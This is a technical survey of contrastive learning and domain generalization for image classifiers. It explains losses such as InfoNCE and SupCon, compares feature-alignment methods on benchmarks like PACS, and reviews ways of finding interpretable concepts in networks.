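# Interpretable concepts as supervision in contrastive representation learning

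## Background: contrastive learning, distribution shift and concepts

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of examples, adjusting it so that related examples produce similar internal representations and unrelated examples produce different ones. In most work, two images count as related if they are crops of one photograph or share a class label, which is an easy rule to apply. A smaller line of research decides which examples are related using concepts, which are properties that many inputs share, such as "beak" or "striped". Researchers hope that a network trained this way will perform better on data unlike its training data. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, so any wider claim, such as one about language models, is extrapolation.

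### Representations and neurons

An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called a representation or embedding, and a small final layer, which turns that vector into a prediction. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the representation has 2,048 entries. Each entry is the output of one neuron, or computing unit, and its value for a given image is the neuron's activation. In *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2022) count a neuron as active on an image when its output passes a threshold, and then look at which images activate it.

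Contrastive methods usually scale two representations to length 1 and compare their directions. The dot product of the scaled vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The squared distance between the scaled vectors equals 2 minus twice their dot product, so a loss written with distances can be the same as one written with dot products.

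### The InfoNCE loss

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It turns training into a multiple-choice test. Take one example, the anchor, together with a related example, the positive, and some unrelated examples, the negatives. The network has to pick the positive out of the line-up, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. Write $z$ for the anchor's representation, $z^+$ for the positive's and $z_k^-$ for those of the negatives:

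$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k^-)/\tau)}
$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts. The 2018 original had no temperature and scored candidates with a learned function. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) used the version above for its method, SimCLR.

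Suppose the anchor is a photo of a dog with representation (1, 0). The positive, another view of the dog, has representation (0.8, 0.6). One negative is a horse at (0.6, 0.8) and the other is a guitar at (0, 1). Their similarities to the anchor are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which give the following probabilities.

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(similarity / 0.5) | Probability at τ = 0.5 | Probability at τ = 0.1 |
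|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (positive) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 53.4% | 88.1% |
| Horse (negative) | 0.6 | 3.32 | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| Guitar (negative) | 0 | 1.00 | 10.8% | 0.03% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.534, or 0.63. Assigning equal probability to the three candidates would give a loss of 1.10. If training raises the second dog view's similarity to 0.95 and lowers the horse's to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.35.

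The last column shows the effect of the temperature. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient of this family of losses and shows that each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its probability. The horse pushes about three times as hard as the guitar at a temperature of 0.5, and about four hundred times as hard at 0.1. At a low temperature, nearly all of the push therefore comes from the negatives that the network places closest to the anchor.

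Negatives also prevent collapse, in which every image gets the same vector. Collapse would be a trivial solution to a loss that only pulled positives together. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), contrastive methods avoid it by pushing unrelated examples apart.

### Where the pairs come from

Self-supervised learning needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and treats the two as a positive pair. In a batch of N images, each view has one positive and 2(N − 1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives at the paper's largest batch size of 8,192. Chen and colleagues pass the representation through a small extra network, the projection head, and compute the loss on its output. They discard the projection head after training.

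Their experiments also show that the quality of the representations depends heavily on the choice of pair. With cropping alone, the network could match two views almost perfectly and still learn poor representations. Chen and colleagues suspected that it was relying on colour, because crops of one photograph have similar colour histograms, and those histograms are enough to tell images apart. Distorting the colours removed this shortcut. A network will use whatever its positive pairs share, since it can lower the loss by matching the colour of the lawn as well as the shape of the dog.

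SimCLR also treats a second dog in the batch as a negative, since nothing marks it as a dog. Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) corrects this with class labels. For an anchor $i$, let $P(i)$ be all the other examples in the batch with the same label, and $A(i)$ all the other examples of any label. The loss that Khosla and colleagues settled on averages the InfoNCE term over every positive:

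$$
\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}
$$

The averaging has to happen outside the logarithm. A ResNet-50 reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the formula above, but 67.4% with the average inside the logarithm. Khosla and colleagues reached 81.4% with the larger ResNet-200, 0.8 points above the best result then reported for that network with ordinary cross-entropy training.

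An image and its caption form a looser kind of pair. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the model CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both map into a common space. A batch of N images and N texts allows N² pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the other N² − N. The loss is the average of two cross-entropies, one for picking the right text for each image and one for picking the right image for each text. The temperature is a learned parameter that starts at 0.07, and a batch holds 32,768 pairs. After training, a user can classify an image by embedding the names of the candidate classes as text and choosing the one closest to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot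 classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task.

A caption can mention several concepts at once, such as a dog, a red collar and a beach, while a class label names only one. But CLIP compresses the whole caption into one vector and compares it with one vector for the whole image.

### Distribution shift and domain generalization

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can make a model much less accurate. Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on a group of natural-image test sets as on ImageNet's validation images. A common explanation is that networks learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a network may use the grass to predict "cow".

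Domain generalization is the usual experimental setting for this problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines it as training a model on labelled data from several domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, so that it predicts well on a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. In domain adaptation, by contrast, the model may use unlabelled examples from the test domain during training. Researchers normally hold out each domain in turn, measure accuracy on it, called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and average the results.

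In multi-source domain generalization, a method has several training domains and can compare them to see what stays the same. Single-source domain generalization allows only one training domain. In *TIDE*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2024) work on this harder version and note that most earlier methods for it relied on augmentation, which means altering training images to imitate other domains.

The baseline in both cases is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the training data and minimizes the average prediction error,

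$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),
$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for image $x_i$, $y_i$ the true label and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. ERM has no term for robustness. Any method that adds one has to assume that something stays constant between the training domains and the unknown test domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

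Five benchmarks recur in this literature. The counts below come from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, and the description of Office-Home's domains follows the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

| Benchmark | Domains | Images | Classes | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 | style and degree of abstraction |
| VLCS | four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 | collection habits, including background and viewpoint |
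| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real-world photo | 15,588 | 65 | style; product images also lack a background |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | the place, and so the scenery around the animal |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographic, painting, quick drawing, real photo, sketch | 586,575 | 345 | style, across many more classes |

These benchmarks test different things. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built PACS for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought photo-only benchmarks were too easy, and they measured a clearly larger gap between domains in PACS than in VLCS. Yet Agarwal and colleagues find that augmentation-based methods handle changes of style reasonably well and VLCS only modestly. Augmentation can easily distort a photo's colours and textures, but giving a bird a new pose in front of a different background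 is much harder. VLCS and Terra Incognita are therefore informative tests for a method claimed to make networks use the right parts of an object, even though they contain only photographs.

Models trained on ImageNet, and CLIP too, usually face seven further test sets that share some or all of ImageNet's classes:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure, so that little changes except the sample.
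- ImageNet Sketch replaces photographs with drawings.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles and in odd places.
- ImageNet-A gathers natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.
- Youtube-BB consists of video frames, which bring motion blur and awkward framing.
- ImageNet-Vid also uses video frames, from a different collection.

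All seven tests use new images. Other tests, such as ImageNet-C, add artificial noise or blur to existing images, and good results on them are weaker evidence of robustness to natural shifts. Khosla and colleagues report that SupCon is more robust on ImageNet-C, for instance, but a study cited by Radford and colleagues found that techniques that help against synthetic shifts often don't help consistently against natural ones.

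### Two kinds of concept

Some concepts start as words. Agarwal and colleagues use visible parts of objects, which they list by asking the language model GPT-3.5 for the stable, distinctive features of each class. For a cat, it returned whiskers, ears and eyes. A person can read such a list and check it against the image, so it matters little whether a person or a language model wrote it. The drawback is that labelling the parts takes labour, because the standard benchmarks have no annotations for them. A list can also leave out features the network needs.

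Other concepts come from the network itself. Liu and colleagues look for neurons that respond to the same images and treat each group as one concept. In their example, neurons 677 and 136 both detect a dog's nose. This method needs no predefined vocabulary, but the groups have no names, and someone has to look at the images that activate a group to judge whether it represents anything. Older interpretability methods connect the two kinds of concepts. Network Dissection compares single neurons with a catalogue of visual concepts, and TCAV measures how sensitive a layer is to a predefined concept.

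Either kind of concept could supply a possible reason why two images belong together, which class labels lack. A label only records that a photo of a dog and a sketch of a dog belong to the same class. The network may therefore minimize the SupCon loss by relying on ears and muzzle, or on any accidental feature that the training dogs share. If training ties "dog" to the muzzle, and sketches have muzzles too, the prediction may still be correct when the images change from photos to sketches.

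A concept that people can understand may not help a network in a new domain. Liu and colleagues give the example of fur, which is often prominent in photos of dogs but rarely appears in sketches or cartoons. A network trained to rely on fur would be easy to interpret but would still fail on the drawings. A useful concept therefore has to be visible in the new domain, and the network has to still detect it there.

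### Where concepts can enter training

One option is to use concepts to choose the pairs. For example, two image regions can form a positive pair because both show eyes, and a region that shows feathers can serve as the negative. Agarwal and colleagues use this method, which requires knowing where the concept is in each image.

Another approach is to keep the same pairs but change the space in which the loss measures similarity. Liu and colleagues still pair images by class, but they condense each image's representation into a short concept vector, with one entry per concept, before comparing them. Two dogs can then match on "nose" even if different neurons detected the nose in each image.

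A designer can also add a layer of concepts to the network. In a concept bottleneck model, the best-known design, the network first predicts which concepts are present and then derives the class from those predictions. Agarwal and colleagues object that such models are limited to a fixed list of concepts and cannot link a concept to a region of the image.

The remaining option applies to models such as CLIP that already respond to a wide range of concepts, an ability that further training may damage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's representations with ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly (by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R). The backbone was unchanged in that experiment, but fine-tuning alters it and so risks damaging the representation itself. To limit this damage,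 a concept-based constraint penalizes the model for drifting away from the concepts it had at the start.

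## The baseline: aligning whole representations

Researchers in domain generalization aligned whole representations before they brought concepts into contrastive training. Feature alignment trains a network to give a photo of a dog and a sketch of a dog nearly the same vector, or at least to make the vectors for photos and sketches have matching statistics as groups. Concept methods relax this requirement. To justify the extra work, they have to outperform feature alignment as well as ERM.

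### Why alignment should help

Suppose sketches of dogs produce the same vectors as photos of dogs. A classifier fitted on the photos takes only the vector as input, so it must give both the same label. If it labels the photos correctly, it will also label the sketches correctly, even though no sketches were used to fit it.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, formalize this as a theorem. They assume that source data is unlimited, that the best prediction for a given image is the same in every domain, and that every label occurs in every domain. Under these conditions, every classifier that is optimal on the source is also optimal on the target if and only if the representation keeps the information needed to predict the label in all domains and has the same support (the set of vectors that can occur) in all of them. Matching support is not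 enough on its own, because a network that gives every image the same vector has identical support everywhere, but its output contains no information about the label.

The theorem requires less than most alignment methods try to achieve. Two domains can have the same support even if a given vector is common in one and rare in the other. Ruan and colleagues point out that most methods try to match the full distributions, which is generally unnecessary and may be too strict to achieve.

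The theorem also requires the matching to include the target domain, which none of these methods can do. Ruan and colleagues prove that if a representation is chosen without any knowledge of the target, then for every target domain on which it beats a constant vector, there are many others on which it does worse. Aligning photos, paintings and cartoons therefore does not guarantee that the representation will beat a constant vector on sketches.

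### Five ways to align

The most direct method is class-conditional contrast. For an anchor $z_i$, the positive $z_i^+$ is another example of the same class, possibly from a different domain, and the negatives $z_j^-$ come from other classes. Liu and colleagues write the loss with squared distances:

$$
\mathcal{L}_f = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(-\|z_i - z_i^+\|^2/2)}{\exp(-\|z_i - z_i^+\|^2/2) + \sum_j \exp(-\|z_i - z_j^-\|^2/2)}
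$$

For vectors of length 1, this is InfoNCE with a temperature of 1 and pairs chosen by class.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, drop the negatives, because negatives often make training unstable unless the batch happens to contain useful ones. Their main loss, for a batch of N images, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|z_i - g(z_j)\|^2,
$$

where $z_j$ is the representation of a random image of the same class and $g$ is a small two-layer network that they add to prevent collapse. A second loss replaces $g(z_j)$ with a random blend of $g$'s outputs for two images of the class, so that the target can mix domains. Kim and colleagues apply both losses to the representation and to the classifier's raw scores, alongside ordinary cross-entropy. They found that the alignment losses came to dominate after the early stage of training. To keep the balance,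 they multiply the alignment loss on the representation by the classification loss whenever the latter is below 1.

CondCAD comes from the paper by Ruan and colleagues. It is a variant of their method CAD (contrastive adversarial domain), which adds a term to a contrastive loss to remove information about the domain. For an image with representation $z$ from domain $d$, the term is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k:\, d_k \neq d} \exp(z_k \cdot z)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k \cdot z)},
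$$

where $k$ runs over the other images in the batch. It is small when the image's nearest neighbours come from other domains, so that its vector reveals little about its own domain. An older method, DANN, pursues the same aim by training a second network to guess the domain while the backbone learns to defeat it. Ruan and colleagues consider such adversarial training hard to do in practice, and CAD needs no second network. CondCAD removes only the domain information that remains once the class is known. The difference matters when, say, horses are more common among the sketches than among the photos. Knowing that an image shows a horse then already says something about its domain, and CAD would push the network to erase part of what identifies a horse.

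Some pairs are also too different to align usefully, such as a detailed photo and a few pencil strokes. *PCL* (Yao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares each image with a proxy, a single vector that stands for a class, instead of with another image. *Aggregation of Disentanglement* (2023) warns that very difficult pairs from different domains can harm generalization.

CORAL uses no pairs at all. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of the representations in each training domain and penalizes the differences. For domains $a$ and $b$ the penalty is, up to scaling,

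$$
\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 + \|C_a - C_b\|_F^2,
$$

where the covariance matrix records how each pair of entries varies together, and the subscript $F$ means that the squared differences are summed over the whole matrix. This penalty ignores class labels. Two domains could have identical means and covariances while the dogs of one coincided with the horses of the other, so it is up to the cross-entropy loss to keep the classes in place. CORAL does need to know which domain each image comes from, and *ERM++* (2023) counts this as a drawback.

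### Penalizing harmless differences

The case against alignment starts from the squared distance, which adds up the differences over every entry of the vector. Liu and colleagues found that several neurons often detect the same thing. For example, a representation might have four entries, two of which respond to noses.

| Image | Nose, neuron A | Nose, neuron B | Ear | Grass | Squared distance from the photo |
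|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartoon of a dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Dog from behind, on a lawn | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

The cartoon shows the same nose and ear as the photo, and the only difference is which neuron detects the nose. In the last image, grass has replaced the nose. The loss penalizes both differences equally, although only the second could mislead a classifier.

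Training can remove the harmless difference by making one neuron respond to both noses while the other stops responding. This doesn't hurt performance on the training domains. But if neuron B is the one that stops responding, and it would have recognized noses in the test domain, the network has lost a useful feature. Liu and colleagues argue that alignment leads to overfitting by reducing the variety of learned features in this way.

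### Collapse

The InfoNCE loss splits into two terms:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)}{\tau} + \log\Big(\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big) + \sum_k \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k^-)/\tau\big)\Big)
$$

The first term falls as positives move closer together, and this closeness is called alignment. The second term falls as the anchor moves away from its negatives, and it favours uniformity, an even spread of vectors over the sphere. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) credit Wang and Isola (2020) with finding that the vectors' relative positions on this sphere are crucial to generalization.

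How well the second term prevents collapse depends on the choice of negatives. SimCLR treats every other image as a negative, so two images of dogs are pushed apart. The class-conditional loss above uses only images of other classes as negatives, so nothing pushes two dog images apart, and a flexible enough network can keep lowering the loss until every dog image has the same vector. This is called class collapse, and negatives from other classes don't prevent it, though they do keep all images from sharing one vector.

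SelfReg has no negatives, but its cross-entropy loss partly replaces them, since no classifier can separate classes that have identical vectors. The added network $g$ gives only limited protection against class collapse. For a given $z_j$, the partner $z_i$ is a random member of the class, and the output that minimizes the average squared distance to a random member is the class mean. If $g$ learns to produce that mean, the remaining loss is the spread of the class around it, which training can reduce only by moving the class's vectors closer together.

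Liu and colleagues measure variety with hyperspherical energy, which treats the vectors as charges on a sphere that repel each other:

$$
E = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \log \frac{1}{\|z_i - z_j\|}
$$

Lower energy means more variety. Two vectors at opposite poles are 2 apart and contribute −0.69 for each ordering of the pair. At a distance of 0.1 the contribution rises to 2.30, and it grows without limit as the vectors merge. When Liu and colleagues plotted the representations of single PACS classes after training with SelfReg and CondCAD, most of them crowded into a narrow region. They suspect the crowding was worse for SelfReg because it relies on positive pairs.

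Crowding may reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues also compare five earlier methods that learn from computer-generated images and are tested on real photographs. Across the five, energy falls from 0.401 to 0.319 while accuracy rises from 56.4% to 64.05%, with one small reversal. That fits their argument, but five methods are a small sample, and they differ in many other respects. Energy also doesn't measure what the variety consists of. Random vectors would spread very evenly over the sphere and have low energy, but they would be useless for classification.

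In one sense, class collapse is even the goal, because classification would be easy if every dog had the same vector in every domain, including the unseen one. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that generalization follows once the variation within each class shrinks to zero across all domains. But training can only shrink this variation in the domains it includes, so sketches from an unseen domain may still have very different vectors from training images of the same class.

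Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two classes and two domains, with training data from only one domain. They construct a map that spreads one training class over the upper arc of a circle and the other over the lower arc. The map minimizes the contrastive loss on pairs of views of the same example, with perfect alignment and uniformity, and it separates the training classes without error. In the second domain it sends each class to the wrong arc, so accuracy is 0%. When they assume augmentation strong enough to connect the two domains, the optimal map gets 100%. The example shows that minimizing the contrastive loss doesn't rule out such a bad map, but not that training would find it, since they built it by hand.

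### Projection heads and other ways to loosen alignment

The objection about harmless differences is strongest when the loss acts directly on the backbone's output, as in Liu and colleagues' formula. With a projection head between the backbone and the loss, as in SimCLR, the backbone's vectors can differ as long as the head maps them to nearby points.

In the four-entry example, a projection head could add the two nose entries together. The photo and the cartoon would then both become (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the dog on the lawn would become (0, 0.6, 0.8). Only the harmful difference would remain, and after training the researcher could discard the head and keep a backbone with both nose detectors intact. A projection head could therefore, in principle, learn the same grouping that concept methods build explicitly. But nothing makes it do so, and it could equally add the nose and grass entries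 together if that lowers the loss on the training domains. A fair test of a concept method needs a baseline with a projection head, to show whether the method's grouping is better than what a head learns unaided.

The network $g$ in SelfReg makes the match somewhat less strict, although it acts on only one side of the comparison. Kim and colleagues report better accuracy with $g$ than without it. Scaling the alignment loss down as the classification loss falls also limits how closely the alignment loss can pull together the representations of a class.

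Another way to counter collapse is to increase uniformity. *Towards Domain-Specific Features Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (2023) credits its gains partly to a more uniform spread of embeddings. Methods that use alignment can also perform well. *Domain Decorrelation with Potential Energy Ranking* (2022) describes a method that packs each class densely regardless of domain, and that won the NICO Challenge at ECCV 2022 with only a ResNet-18. The method also filters out domain information in stages, so the result can't be attributed to the contrastive loss alone.

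### How much accuracy alignment has gained

Liu and colleagues tabulate the accuracy of these methods on four benchmarks. Every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which was a common backbone at the time but is modest now. MMD also matches distributions, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
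|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 61.00 |
| SelfReg | 85.6 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 60.50 |
| CondCAD | 85.0 | 67.4 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 60.20 |
| PCL | 85.3 | 68.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 59.98 |
| ERM | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 59.75 |
| DANN | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 58.63 |
| MMD | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 54.13 |

The best alignment method beats ERM by only 1.25 points. SelfReg gains 0.75 points and PCL about 0.2, while DANN and MMD do worse than no alignment at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose DomainBed test suite supplied the protocol, found a similar gap across seven benchmarks, with 67.5% for CORAL and 66.6% for ERM. None of the improvements over ERM in their study was statistically significant. They also note that most of these methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. A score close to ERM's may therefore mean only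 that the search selected settings with almost no alignment.

Liu and colleagues discount CORAL's strong result by classing it among the methods that "peek" at the target domain during training. This is wrong for the numbers in the table, which match the CORAL figures in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe CORAL as matching statistics across the training domains. Their software gives each algorithm one batch per training domain, and a user would have to extend it to give any method unlabelled test images. The mistake probably arose because Sun and Saenko devised CORAL for domain adaptation, where a method may use such images. CORAL is therefore a fair competitor, and a concept method needs to beat its 61.00 as well as ERM's 59.75.

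The gains also shrink under a common protocol. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments on PACS, SelfReg raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.6% with a ResNet-18, averaged over 20 runs. Under DomainBed's rules, with the larger ResNet-50, SelfReg beats ERM on PACS by 0.1 points.

Simpler changes have improved accuracy more than alignment has. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, reaches 88.1% on PACS and 50.0% on Terra Incognita without any alignment. Liu and colleagues added the SupCon loss, which compares images with each other, to SWAD and got 88.2% and 49.8%, which is no real change. PCL, which compares images with proxies instead, reached 88.7% and 52.2%, with the larger gain on Terra Incognita.

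### Alignment in the age of large pretrained models

Using a larger pretrained model can improve accuracy more than changing the training method. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representations of a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 backbone, a type of transformer. It averaged 65.1% on the same four benchmarks, four points more than CORAL with a ResNet-50, although on Terra Incognita it reached only 37.5%, far below ERM's 46.1%. Aligning features with CondCAD raised the average to 65.6%. With CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone, however, CondCAD lowered it from 59.6% to 59.1%. These results suggest that alignment adds little to a backbone that already generalizes well, and can slightly reduce its accuracy.

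More recent work tries to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues report that adding a plain contrastive loss to ERM, with two views of one image as the positive pair, makes domain generalization worse. They still align positive pairs, but they use stronger augmentation, form the pairs across domains, and tie the fine-tuned representations to those of the original pretrained model. They chose the last step after plotting representations of PACS images. In the pretrained model, images of one class were scattered, but the training and test domains were still connected. After ERM training, many classes blurred together in the middle of the plot. They report that the combination beats earlier methods on five benchmarks, but because it includes several changes, the result gives little evidence of how much alignment helps on its own.

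Suzuki and colleagues studied a related problem, how closely an image's new embedding should match its old one when CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet. An existing method, SnD, trains the image embeddings to stay identical. Suzuki and colleagues let them move, provided that all embeddings of a reference set of images and captions move by the same vector, which preserves their relative positions. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, 82.4% for SnD and 82.5% for their method. On five shifted test sets, SnD averaged 60.7% and their method 63.2%.

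## Finding concepts and checking that they are real

A method that compares images by concept needs a list of concepts and a way to score how strongly each is present in an image. Researchers have taken these from human annotators, language models and the activations of trained networks. Each source has its own typical failures, and a network trained on a bad concept may learn to match images for the wrong reason.

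### Concepts that start as words

The most direct approach is to pay annotators to record which attributes each image shows, or to outline them pixel by pixel. The labels can serve as concept vectors themselves or be used to train a small classifier for each concept, but collecting them is expensive and the list of concepts may be incomplete.

A language model can produce the list much more cheaply. The researcher embeds each item with CLIP's text network and scores the concept by the cosine similarity between this vector and an image's embedding, so nobody has to label an image. But Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, point out that such lists often include things no image can show, such as the taste of a food. The language model also has no information about what the image network can detect. It may list a colour or a spatial relationship that the network captures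 poorly, and the similarity score will still look usable. A score for the whole image also doesn't show where the concept is, so Agarwal and colleagues locate object parts with a diffusion model.

Gong and colleagues therefore start by using a sparse autoencoder (explained below) to find features inside CLIP. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each feature most, and a language model summarizes the descriptions into candidate concepts. The language model then scores the candidates so that the researchers can drop those that are hard to see, describe the background or don't help tell classes apart. An algorithm picks from the remaining concepts one at a time, choosing those whose text embeddings best rebuild the image embeddings.

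A classifier that uses only the rebuilt embeddings averages 86.97% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings and 85.72% for LaBo, an earlier method that uses concepts from a language model. The concepts therefore retain most of the information needed for classification, at least on test images from the same datasets. The concepts may still overlap, because the algorithm requires only that their text embeddings be linearly independent, and two nearly parallel vectors meet that condition.

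### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, start from a neuron and look for a word that fits it. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them at the level of pixels. A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a map of activations over the image. For each neuron $k$, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. They enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that annotators labelled with concept $c$, the neuron's score for the concept is the intersection over union:

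$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}
$$

A neuron counts as a detector if its highest score exceeds 0.04, and it receives the label with that score. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the marked regions cover only 0.5% of locations. If a concept fills 5% of the dataset, a neuron can score at most about 0.1 on it, even if all the neuron's marked regions fall on the concept.

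The method requires no training, only a pass over Broden, but it can't identify a concept that Broden lacks. Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether the labels described the images that most activated each neuron of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of the descriptions written by people in the last layer and 82% in the first.

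Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions in the representation. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which mixes the neurons without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so neurons match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. But the network would make exactly the same predictions if its next layer undid the rotation, so a network can classify equally well without neurons that match concepts this well.

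*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons from the same layer without using concept labels. For each neuron of InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, it collects the 200 images that activate the neuron most, out of 1.2 million. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two neurons that share 100 of their 200 images score 100/300, or 0.33.

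Comparing every pair of neurons would be slow, so a hashing method puts neurons with similar sets of images into the same group with high probability. This grouping is loose, since by the formula Park and colleagues give, two neurons that share only 36 images have about an 86% chance of being grouped together. It can also group car neurons with road neurons, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. A second step compares where in the image the neurons respond and separates those whose active regions overlap too little. The whole process took less than a day on a workstation with eight GPUs.

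Park and colleagues then showed 244 online workers image patches for six neurons at a time, usually five from one group and one intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for hand-picked groups. When all six neurons were random, the corresponding error rate was 30.6%, which shows how readily people see patterns that aren't there. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) notes that the groups depend on the layer. Liu and colleagues build Concept Contrast on a similar grouping.

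### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Park and colleagues mention one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but few concepts are present in any one image, so they rarely cause confusion. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts like this:

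| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's nose | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 |

Each concept has its own pattern, but neither neuron has a single meaning. If a contrastive loss used neuron A as its "nose" concept, it would treat a dog's nose and a wheel as a partial match. In a new domain with many wheels and few noses, the neuron would mostly detect wheels.

Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each neuron, which hides any other meanings it has. NeuroCartography can't split a neuron, so all of its meanings enter the group. Inspecting the neuron's top 200 images may not reveal these meanings, because those images are less than 0.02% of the 1.2 million and the neuron's weaker activations may come from something else.

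### Directions fitted from examples

A concept that spreads over several neurons may still have its own direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method that fits this direction from examples. To find the direction for "striped", a user collects striped images (the experiments used as few as 30, from a search engine) and random images. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction $v_C$.

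TCAV then tests whether the network's predictions depend on it. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $h_k$ computes the raw score for class $k$ from it, the sensitivity is

$$
S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C .
$$

A positive sensitivity means that a small step in the striped direction raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.9 if 90 of 100 images have one. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a network that barely uses stripes could get the same score as one that relies on them.

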